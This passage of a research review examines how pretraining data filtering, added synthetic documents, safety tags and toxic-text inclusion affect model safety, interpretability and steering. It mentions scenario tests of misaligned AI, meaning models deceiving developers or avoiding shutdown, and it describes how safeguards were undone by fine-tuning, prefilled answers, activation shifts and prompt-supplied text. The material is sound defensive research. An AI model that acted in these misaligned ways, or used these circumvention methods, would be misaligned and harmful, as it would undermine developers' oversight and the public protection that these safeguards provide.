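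The team also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model after pretraining. This method trains small additions to the network that scramble its activations on harmful text and preserve them on harmless text. Before any retraining, circuit breaking protected the model about as well as filtering did. But the filtered models resisted the full 10,000 steps of retraining, which the team describes as more than a tenfold improvement over safeguards added after pretraining. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores on the proxy test did not change.

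The filtered models were not the most resistant to one attack, in which the team added optimised shifts to the models' activations. The attack worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed when the options were hidden, so the team suspects that the shifts improved the models' test-taking rather than recovering knowledge of biology. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection against this attack.

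The computing time for ten thousand steps is a small barrier to an attacker. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, compared with about 15,600 chip-hours for the original training. *Deep Ignorance* argues that good data would be harder to get than computing time, and cites a cost of over $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and tests. How much an attacker could do with cheaper data is unknown.

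The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract, as it might if the model could search the web. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and text supplied in the prompt. The team argues that someone who can find the right text may not need the model. This is reasonable for simple facts but less so for problems that require combining many sources.

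### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one paragraph is a problem. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology. About 23% of their documents contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in those were not medical.

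The study tested two methods. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With token removal, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a placeholder replaces each one so the model never reads it.

To measure the effect, they compared models by computing budget. Suppose a filtered model trained with budget $C_f$ predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller budget $C_u$. The slowdown is then

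$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_u}$$

The slowdown grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was over 7,000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, computation grows with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold slowdown then leaves the model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the exact figure may be an extrapolation.

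Question answering is a fairer test than loss, because filtering tokens directly affects the loss on those tokens. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model described a cold as "a lack of heat". Scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects. Among 521-million-parameter models, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical knowledge.

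Rathi and Radford retrained their models on medical text until the models matched the unfiltered one, so they measured something close to $T$. They compared filtering with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, recovery took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal. Filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size, but larger models also needed less retraining relative to their pretraining budget.

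The factor of 1.5 for document filtering is much weaker than the *Deep Ignorance* result. The *Deep Ignorance* filter was deliberately overinclusive, while Rathi and Radford set their document filter to balance missed pages against false alarms, and many of the pages it kept contained some medical text. Document filtering may therefore need to be very thorough to provide much tamper resistance, although the two experiments also used different post-training safeguards and measures of recovery.

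Filtering also needs to start early. When Rathi and Radford began masking medical tokens 40% of the way through training, the effect was about ten times weaker than with masking throughout.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Removing text about a subject may work for facts but not for behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise scientific knowledge comes from few documents, while a tendency such as complying with harmful requests requires no particular fact. It tests this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one of them trained on text filtered for toxicity and other harms. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was much easier to attack with a prompt full of harmful examples. These results fit the hypothesis but come from only one pair of small models.

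*Alignment Pretraining* is a larger test. It covers misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers don't want, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The researchers used a word list to remove documents about AI, which flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text, and resampled other documents to replace them. For other models, they kept all the original text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI behaves well or badly in a difficult situation.

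The models had 6.9 billion parameters. The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the other 1,503 were held out. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices. In the last column, the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, held-out scenarios | After post-training, covered scenarios |
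|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 |
| AI text removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| Unfiltered, good AI added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 |
| AI text removed, good AI added | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Unfiltered, bad AI added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing text about AI, and doing both was only slightly better than adding examples alone. This is plausibly because many of the added documents describe an AI considering the harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered model was trained on hardly any text about AI in such situations.

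The benefit of filtering is also uncertain. Guessing would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 44.7% may partly reflect confusion. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, which could explain some of the difference between it and the filtered model. The result for the added documents is less affected by this problem, because scores that far below 50% require consistent choices.

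The researchers also retrained the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same. This is evidence of resistance only to harmless retraining, because the retraining wasn't intended to make the models misaligned. The added documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four points. Some of that drop could be chance, since each set-up was run only once.

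### Teaching from harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* combines filtering with rewriting. A language model rewrites some harmful text to make it safer, and tags at random positions mark other text as harmful. A decoding method, SafeBeam, then uses what the trained model has learned about the tags to steer its output away from harmful text.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that even a perfectly safe corpus can teach harmful behaviour. They invented facts about drugs and their effects, and treated stating a drug's side effect as safe but telling someone which drug would cause a particular harm as unsafe. Small models trained without any of the unsafe text could still work out which drug would cause a given harm by reversing the facts about side effects.

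After safety training, these models refused direct requests. But when an attacker supplied the first words of the answer, the filtered model gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the harmful text led to higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero but cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Filtering real hazardous topics involves the same tradeoff, since a filter must either remove useful facts or leave enough of them for a capable model to infer the rest.

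Li and colleagues propose adding safety verdicts to the text instead. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, adds "Safe" or "Unsafe" after each one. A marker that ends the text follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop. In the artificial world, combining filtering with these verdicts reduced the two attack rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on ordinary questions.

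They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu with verdicts added. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, compared with over 75% for both an ordinary model and the *Safety Pretraining* model. Even with SafeBeam, the *Safety Pretraining* model complied with more than 60%.

However, the 7% figure assumes that the developer keeps the weights and controls the fine-tuning, so that it can mix a few safety examples into the customer's data and change the prompt format to make the model start with a verdict. Without these two measures, the rate rose to 79.5%. The method therefore offers little tamper resistance for a model with public weights.

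### Which side effects the researchers measured

These experiments mostly measure general ability and resistance to attack. *Alignment Pretraining* also uses a personality questionnaire, and post-training removed most of the differences between models' results. None of the main experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, *Alignment Pretraining*, *Beyond Safe Data* or Rathi and Radford's paper compares how well the models serve different social groups or dialects.

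Rathi and Radford come closest to testing interpretability, though they didn't test whether filtered models' internal features were easier for people to understand. They trained linear probes on their models' activations and found that the probes could distinguish medical from other text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. Within medicine, probes on small token-filtered models were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. These results may explain why the 1.8-billion-parameter token-removal model learned to refuse health questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered model, since it only had to recognise an unfamiliar subject, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its models partly so that others could study how a lack of knowledge affects a network's internal workings.

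Fairness is worth testing because filtering could remove more text about places where infectious diseases are common. The *Deep Ignorance* word list includes "microcephaly" and the name of a common mosquito, and Rathi and Radford's method labelled a news report about a skin disease in Syria as partly medical. *Beyond Safe Data* relies on Qwen3Guard, and in the June 2026 audit, a Qwen3Guard model flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often than those mentioning cisgender people. The audit's sample may exaggerate that gap, but a model trained on such flags could learn to stop more often in the middle of harmless text about transgender people. Researchers could check this by having the finished model continue matched harmless passages about each group and counting how often it stops early.

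## Term frequency and simplified text: how readable a model's internals become

A model can answer questions about a rare subject correctly but store the answers in a form that researchers find hard to read. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model represents facts more simply when they appear more often in its training text. They measured this with the linear relational embedding, which Hernandez and colleagues applied to modern language models in 2024.

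### One fact as a linear map

A good model continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the activation at the end of the name in a middle layer, and $o$ the final-layer activation at "the", from which the model predicts the instrument. Many layers of non-linear computation lie between the two. A linear relational embedding replaces them with one matrix and one vector:

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

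To find $W$, researchers compute a Jacobian for each of eight musicians. Each Jacobian is a matrix of how much every number in $o$ changes when a number in $s$ changes slightly. $W$ is the average of the eight Jacobians, multiplied by a constant because the average alone underestimates the slope. The vector $b$ is the average of what remains when the Jacobian times $s$ is subtracted from $o$. For some relations, the same $W$ and $b$ work for nearly every other subject, for example by mapping Cat Stevens to the guitar.

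Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map predicts the same next token as the full model. Causality measures whether the map can be used to change the model's answer. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, researchers take the final activation $o'$ of a guitarist and work backwards with an approximate inverse of $W$:

$$s' = s + W^{+}(o' - o)$$

They replace $s$ with $s'$ and let the model finish its computation. Causality is the share of these edits that succeed. Merullo and colleagues mostly rely on this score because a model that gives the same answer to everything, as early checkpoints often do, can score highly on faithfulness. The name refers to intervening on the model's activations, so a high score does not show what in the training data produced the map.

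### Co-occurrence and linearity

The study covers 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. The team dropped one relation because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". For two OLMo models, they counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object, at eight points over about two trillion tokens. For GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, they counted documents in the Pile.

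A relation's average co-occurrence count had a correlation of 0.82 with its causality score. The correlations were lower for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) and the object alone (0.59). With 24 relations, the 95% interval around 0.82 would run from roughly 0.6 to 0.9. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations above these counts:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per subject–object pair |
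|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

The thresholds also held early in training. Relations that had passed the threshold after 41 billion tokens were already very likely to have a good linear map, so the effect isn't only due to the model becoming more capable.

Stars and their constellations are the clearest case of a relation that a model can recall but doesn't represent linearly. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. The star-constellation pairs co-occurred about 21 times on average. Such cases are unusual, since accuracy and causality in the final model differed by 11 points or less on average. A filter that made a relation less linear would probably also make the model worse at recalling it, so the loss of readability would be hard to separate from the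 loss of knowledge.

### Could a filter take a relation below the threshold?

If the pairs in a relation co-occur 3,000 times on average in an unfiltered corpus and a filter removes four fifths of those passages, the remaining 600 are below the OLMo-7B threshold. Researchers might then no longer find a good linear map for the relation in a model trained for one pass over the filtered corpus. Even the original 3,000 would have been too few for a model like OLMo-1B.

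The calculation changes if the developer keeps the amount of training fixed. Let $c$ be the count during training without the filter, $r_{pair}$ the share of the pair's passages that the filter keeps, $r_{all}$ the share of all text that it keeps, and $N$ and $N'$ the numbers of training tokens before and after. The new count is

$$c' = c \cdot \frac{r_{pair}}{r_{all}} \cdot \frac{N'}{N}$$

If the filter keeps 20% of all text and training lasts as long as before, the count stays at 3,000. If it keeps 10% of all text but only 2% of the pair's passages, the count falls to 600. A filter that favours educational pages could therefore raise the count for capital cities and lower it for musicians. The formula also counts a repeated passage the same as a new one, which may be wrong for this purpose if the developer repeats text to replace what was removed.

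Averages can also hide what happens to rare facts. If a relation has 100 pairs, of which 10 co-occur 29,000 times each and 90 co-occur 100 times each, the average is 2,990. A filter that removed every mention of the 90 rarer pairs would lower the average only to 2,900, still well above the OLMo-7B threshold.

It is also unclear whether linear maps form below a threshold. Merullo and colleagues write in their abstract that the maps form "consistently (but not exclusively)" above it, which implies that they may sometimes form below it, but write in their conclusion that lower frequencies will not produce them. The three models differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't explain why their thresholds differ.

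The larger problem is that the evidence is correlational. Merullo and colleagues didn't vary a filter or change how often any fact appeared, and they say the cost of retraining prevented them from making causal claims. Frequent relations may be easier to represent for other reasons. For example, many may involve countries, which have short, familiar names and leave few possible answers.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. On the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3, a linear map's faithfulness, the share of cases where it matched the model's own answer, was 87.5% for capitals but 7.5% for people's fathers. The team used the neutral prompt "is known for" to estimate the words the model was likely to produce about each subject, without any information about the relation. The higher this estimate ranked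 the model's answer, the higher faithfulness tended to be, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models.

They conclude that a relation is linear to the extent that the subject already makes the answer prominent. This is compatible with a frequency effect, since a model may strongly associate Miles Davis with the trumpet because the two often appear together. But if their conclusion holds, a filter could affect linearity by changing the other passages about Miles Davis in the corpus, even if the number of trumpet passages stayed the same.

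Rohweder and colleagues also found a flaw in the dataset that both teams used. The tests use only the first token of an answer, and when the model was asked where 91 people had studied, its answer began with "University" for 54 of them. A map that always produced that token would score 59% on faithfulness without identifying any university.

There is some causal evidence that frequency affects behaviour. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and Elazar (2026) trained 163-million-parameter models on natural text mixed with synthetic examples of an entity-comparison task. The models first relied on a shortcut based on how common each entity was. Making all entities equally common weakened the shortcut and helped the models learn the task faster. Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents mentioning both halves of a fact and resumed training.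 Researchers could test the effect of frequency on linear maps by using this method and then measuring causality as well as accuracy.

Merullo and colleagues also worked in reverse, estimating word frequencies in an unknown corpus from the quality of a model's linear maps. They fitted a predictor on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten of the true count in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a predictor based on the model's probabilities and accuracy. Individual estimates can be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The method was barely better than guessing the average for co-occurrences, which are the quantity the thresholds refer to.

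### Models trained on children's stories

A more drastic kind of curation replaces web text with very simple text. For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories from this corpus. Eldan and Li also reported evidence, which they call preliminary, that such models are easier to interpret.

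TinyStories ran 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, through a model with one million parameters and looked at which tokens activated individual neurons most strongly. Of the first two neurons in the second-to-last layer, one responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence and the other to verbs describing the action. A neuron in another layer responded to adjectives. The neuron chosen for having the largest activations responded when a story introduced its main character. In GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and learned from web text, neither of the two neurons examined had an apparent role.

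They also examined the 16 attention heads of a one-layer story model. An attention head determines which earlier tokens the model draws on at each position. Several heads attended to tokens a fixed distance back, while others linked words to the story's characters or objects. In one head, every "the" and "a" attended to "banana", even the "the" in "the park". Because the model has only one layer, its heads influence the output directly, which makes their roles easier to see.

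The neuron comparison changes the text and the model size together. If $R$ is some measure of readability, the difference between the two models is

$$R(\text{small, stories}) - R(\text{large, web}) = \underbrace{R(\text{small, stories}) - R(\text{small, web})}_{\text{effect of text}} + \underbrace{R(\text{small, web}) - R(\text{large, web})}_{\text{effect of size}}$$

The experiment measures only the combined effect of model size and training data. Separating the two would require a one-million-parameter model trained on web text. Testing on children's stories also puts GPT2-XL at a disadvantage, because a neuron that responds to legal language or computer code would have nothing to respond to, so its strongest activations would look random. The experiment examined only two of that model's roughly 300,000 neurons.

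Simple text may still help interpretability indirectly, by making very small models good enough to be worth studying. However, these models also contain less to study. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), an interpretability paper that uses the same stories, predicts that models trained on them will not contain highly intricate circuits.

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, did hold model size fixed. They found that 59% of the TinyStories texts contain the phrase "once upon a time", and had GPT-4o-mini write a more varied collection, SimpleStories, whose most common four-word phrase appears in 7.5% of texts. They then trained a one-layer model with eight million parameters on each collection. The models' design lets researchers calculate directly from the weights how strongly each token promotes each possible next token.

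In both models, many of the 10,000 strongest of these links simply joined fragments of a word, such as "anx" and "iety". The TinyStories model had more links between whole words, and its strongest link went from the start of a text to "once". Between 6% and 10% of its strongest links involved stray characters, apparently from encoding errors in the corpus. This is good evidence that repetition and errors in a corpus are visible in the model's weights.

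The comparison is weaker evidence for the claim in the SimpleStories abstract that the dataset makes models more interpretable. A link from the start of a text to "once" is easy to understand, and Finke and colleagues acknowledge that nothing yet replaces researchers' own judgement of how easy a model is to work with. Both collections are also simple, so the comparison shows the effect of variety and cleanliness rather than simplicity.

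Comparing stories with web text at a fixed model size would not isolate the effect of simplicity either. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) criticises an earlier comparison of children's books with Wikipedia because the two also differ in topic, register and diversity. A better test would be to rewrite a single corpus in simpler words while keeping its content, then train models of the same size on both versions.

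### Sparse autoencoders

Larger models rarely have neurons as tidy as those in the story models. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) describes the usual explanation, superposition, in which several overlapping features share the same neuron. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull them apart. It turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of feature values $f$, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

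ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises many active features. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features, for example 80 per token on average. The full set of features is called a dictionary.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, used sparse autoencoders to study what happens inside models trained on their own output. This matters for curation because web crawls contain more and more machine-written text, which developers can remove or leave in. The team had Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2-2B each generate about five million tokens, trained each model further on its own text, and repeated the cycle for five generations. A control copy of each model had the same amount of training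 on fresh human-written text.

By the fifth generation, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. Relative to the control, an autoencoder trained on the original model also fitted each successive generation worse. In Gemma, a late layer changed a lot, while an early layer barely changed.

Training the autoencoder further on each new generation largely restored its reconstruction, but in Pythia it didn't restore the usefulness of single features. The researchers trained probes for 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. Probes that used all the features worked about as well as in the control, but probes restricted to the best one or two stayed worse, so the information was still there but spread over more features. Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind.

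A small example shows how reconstruction can recover when single features don't. Suppose feature $z_1$ identifies professors, and an unrelated feature $z_2$ varies by the same amount. An autoencoder could instead learn

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The rotation loses no information, because $z_1 = (z_1' - z_2')/\sqrt{2}$, and a probe that uses both features works as well as before. But neither new feature has a correlation stronger than 0.71 with the original professor feature. Gupte and colleagues use this argument to show that the effect is possible, but they don't claim that their autoencoders rotated features in this way.

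The Pythia result might therefore come from how the old autoencoder adapted rather than from the model. Training new autoencoders from scratch on both copies would help settle this. The experiment also had only one training run for each combination of model and kind of text. Its synthetic text contained no human writing, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm a more realistic mixture would do.

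### Different features from the same data

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds can learn substantially different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) cite this earlier finding in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* and test how agreement between autoencoders depends on the amount of training data. They trained autoencoders on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million.

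To compare two dictionaries, they paired every feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder weights, which detect a feature, and the decoder weights, which write it back into the activation. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. The table shows the percentage of shared features for two types of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B.

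| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smallest size, so an autoencoder can describe a model's activations well even when most of its features don't reappear in another run. In one moderately similar pair of features, the one from the smaller run responded to medical topics, while the one from the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

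Even these percentages may be too high for independent runs. In two of the three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which contain at least 16,000 features each. That would be very unlikely unless both autoencoders started from the same random weights. Still, the disagreement may matter less than it seems. Ghosh and colleagues cite work suggesting that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in groups whose combined directions reappear.

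To tell whether a filter changes a model's features, researchers need to know how much features vary between autoencoders and between pretraining seeds when the data stays the same. Suppose autoencoders trained on a filtered and an unfiltered model share 30% of their features. If two autoencoders trained on the same model also share only 30%, there is no sign of a filter effect. If they share 60%, the models differ, but the pretraining seed could be the cause. Separating the effects of the filter and the seed requires several models per corpus, as in the jailbreak comparison of 25 recipes, and several autoencoders per model. The experiment that adds 4chan posts to a clean corpus uses probes and a measure of how entangled features are, rather than autoencoders.

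The autoencoder's own training data can also change how interpretable a model appears. One common score measures how well a language model's description of a feature, written from examples, predicts where the feature is active in new text. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from the same language model, using either random samples or samples chosen to be as different from each other as possible. The diverse samples gave higher scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but worse reconstruction. A fair comparison of models trained on two corpora would therefore need autoencoders trained on the same text, though that text might still resemble one model's training data more than the other's.

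## Adding 4chan text to a clean corpus: internal representation, steering and attacks

Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering might also make toxic output harder to suppress after pretraining. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tests this idea by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, to a clean corpus. The Harvard team expected the toxic text to give a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which developers could use to reduce toxic output. They measured how the models represented toxicity, how toxic their output was and how well they resisted an attack.

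### Superposition and entanglement

A language model represents many features of a text, such as whether it is toxic or whether it is about medicine. Each feature corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's activations. A space can hold only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions, and a model represents far more features than that, so some directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes its main drawback, which is that changing one feature also changes others.

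To see why this matters for steering, let $v$ be the direction for toxicity and $u$ the direction for medicine, both of length 1. Steering moves an activation $x$ a distance $\alpha$ away from toxicity, which also changes its position along the medicine direction:

$$x' = x - \alpha v, \qquad u \cdot x' = u \cdot x - \alpha\,(u \cdot v)$$

A shift of 10 units moves the activation 8 units along the medicine direction if the cosine $u \cdot v$ is 0.8, but only 1 unit if the cosine is 0.1.

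The Harvard team defines the entanglement of a feature as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's direction:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

They take the absolute value because two opposite directions interfere with each other as much as two identical ones.

There is a limit to how far apart $N$ directions can be in $M$ dimensions. The squared cosines of all ordered pairs, including each direction paired with itself, add up to at least $N^2/M$. Subtracting the $N$ self-pairs and dividing by the other $N(N-1)$ gives the smallest possible average. The largest squared cosine can't be below the average, so

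$$\max_i \mathcal{E}_i \geq \sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

For 12 features in four dimensions, this is $\sqrt{8/44}$, or 0.43. No real arrangement reaches that value, but one gives every feature an entanglement of 0.5.

The team tested how entanglement depends on frequency by training tiny transformers with four-dimensional activations. The training text came from three artificial random processes that used the same four symbols. Each process had four characteristic sequences, which gave 12 features. The team made one process rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained ten models on each mixture.

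The features of the rare process were the most entangled. As the process became more common, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of around 0.8. Merullo and colleagues had found only a correlation between frequency and linear representations. In this experiment, the researchers changed the frequency themselves, so the result is causal, though only for a toy model.

Even the common features in the toy model were hardly better separated than twelve directions chosen at random in four dimensions, which would have an average entanglement of about 0.84. The toy model therefore doesn't show that common features each get their own direction.

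Entanglement can also be useful. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out that overlap between related features may carry meaning and help a model generalise. A model might reasonably represent toxicity and anger by similar directions, but the entanglement measure would count this overlap the same as one between toxicity and medicine. Training on more examples of a feature may also not generally make a model separate it from others. In one of the small models in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, which can exploit correlations between words. The model represented 4,073 other words in a non-linear way that filters out more of the interference.

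### Training on C4 and 4chan

For the main experiment, the team trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and varied the share of text from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models with different seeds for each share.

The team treats C4 as almost completely clean and 4chan as almost completely toxic. But about 2% of C4's pages are toxic according to *Towards Safer Pretraining*, so even the model trained without 4chan text was trained on some toxic text.

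Adding 4chan text did little harm to general ability. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52% at every share of 4chan text tested. Among checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The models also became steadily better at classifying ToxiGen texts as toxic or non-toxic as the share increased.

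### Probing for toxicity

To examine the models' internals, the team trained a separate probe on each of the 384 attention heads. Each probe used the head's activation at the last token of a ToxiGen text to predict whether human annotators had considered the text toxic. A fifth of the 8,960 texts served as the test set.

The team compared only the 0% and 25% models. Average probe accuracy was slightly higher in the 25% model, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18 points. The 25% model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which matters for steering because the team steered only the best heads.

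The interval describes variation between heads, not between training runs. All 384 heads in a model come from the same pretraining run, so a difference between two runs could affect many of them at once. The team trained two seeds per corpus but didn't report how much average probe accuracy differed between models trained on the same text.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* provides better evidence that toxic text improves probes. The researchers trained a late checkpoint of OLMo-1B on about four billion more tokens, replacing roughly 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They ran each version three times. Probes for toxicity worked better on these models than on the original, but they did not improve when the researchers used only the non-toxic sentences from Reddit. The 4chan experiment has no such control, so on its own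 it can't rule out that models benefit from forum text in general.

Neither experiment shows that toxicity became less entangled in the larger models. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* concludes that it did, but the team measured entanglement only in the toy transformers. A probe can classify texts accurately even when its direction overlaps heavily with that of another feature, such as profanity or mentions of minorities.

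Another of the team's tests shows some sign of such overlap. They trained probes on a different dataset and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model trained only on C4 and 11 for the one also trained on 4chan text. But the first list includes "Gay", and the second includes "Jew" and "Jews". Shifting activations away from these directions might make a model less likely to mention these groups at all.

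### From probes to steering

The team used inference-time intervention, a steering method that shifts activations along the probe directions while the model generates text. They applied it to 30 heads at weak (4), medium (8) and strong (12) strength.

Better probes plausibly lead to better steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that simple measures of how well a concept separates in a model's activations strongly correlate with how well steering works, even after controlling for layer and dataset. In an artificial test with known features, better separation also correlated with a more accurate estimate of the true direction.

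But cleaner separation doesn't guarantee safer behaviour. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, probes separated safe from harmful text best when pretraining included rewritten and tagged harmful text from the start. With ordinary decoding, however, the safest base models had trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining.

The Harvard team measured toxicity by having the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, whose toxic texts target 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective scored the continuations, and the table gives the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the loss on OpenWebText, which shows how much each intervention damaged the model's general ability to predict text.

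| 4chan share | Intervention | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| 0% | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
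| 10% | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it was less toxic than the clean model at every steering strength on ToxiGen, and also on RealToxicityPrompts.

The best share of 4chan text under steering was 10%. Above that, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the clean model. The team probed the 25% model, whose toxicity was harder to steer away than the 10% model's, so the probe comparison can't explain why 10% worked best. The team chose the 10% model after seeing the ToxiGen results, and this choice slightly favours it in the table. They advise developers to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

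### Toxicity at equal cost

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is misleading, because steering does more damage to the model trained with 4chan text. Strong steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.28 (perplexity rose from 13.5 to 17.8) and the other model's by 0.61 (from 13.7 to 25.3). A model can become less toxic simply by writing less coherently, so a fair comparison uses settings with similar losses.

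Medium steering on the 10% model and strong steering on the clean model give almost the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the 10% model does much better on ToxiGen, scoring 8.19 against the clean model's 19.82. It has no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts, where it scores 14.28 and the clean model scores 13.33.

The results from gentler interventions support the team's claim more strongly. With weak steering, the 10% model has a loss of 2.65 and scores 16.25 on ToxiGen and 20.09 on RealToxicityPrompts. Interpolating between the clean model's weak and medium settings gives scores of about 34.5 and 23.9 at the same loss. With the prompt, which asks for respectful and unbiased text, both models have a loss of 2.62, and the 10% model scores 3 points lower than the clean model on ToxiGen and 6 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts.

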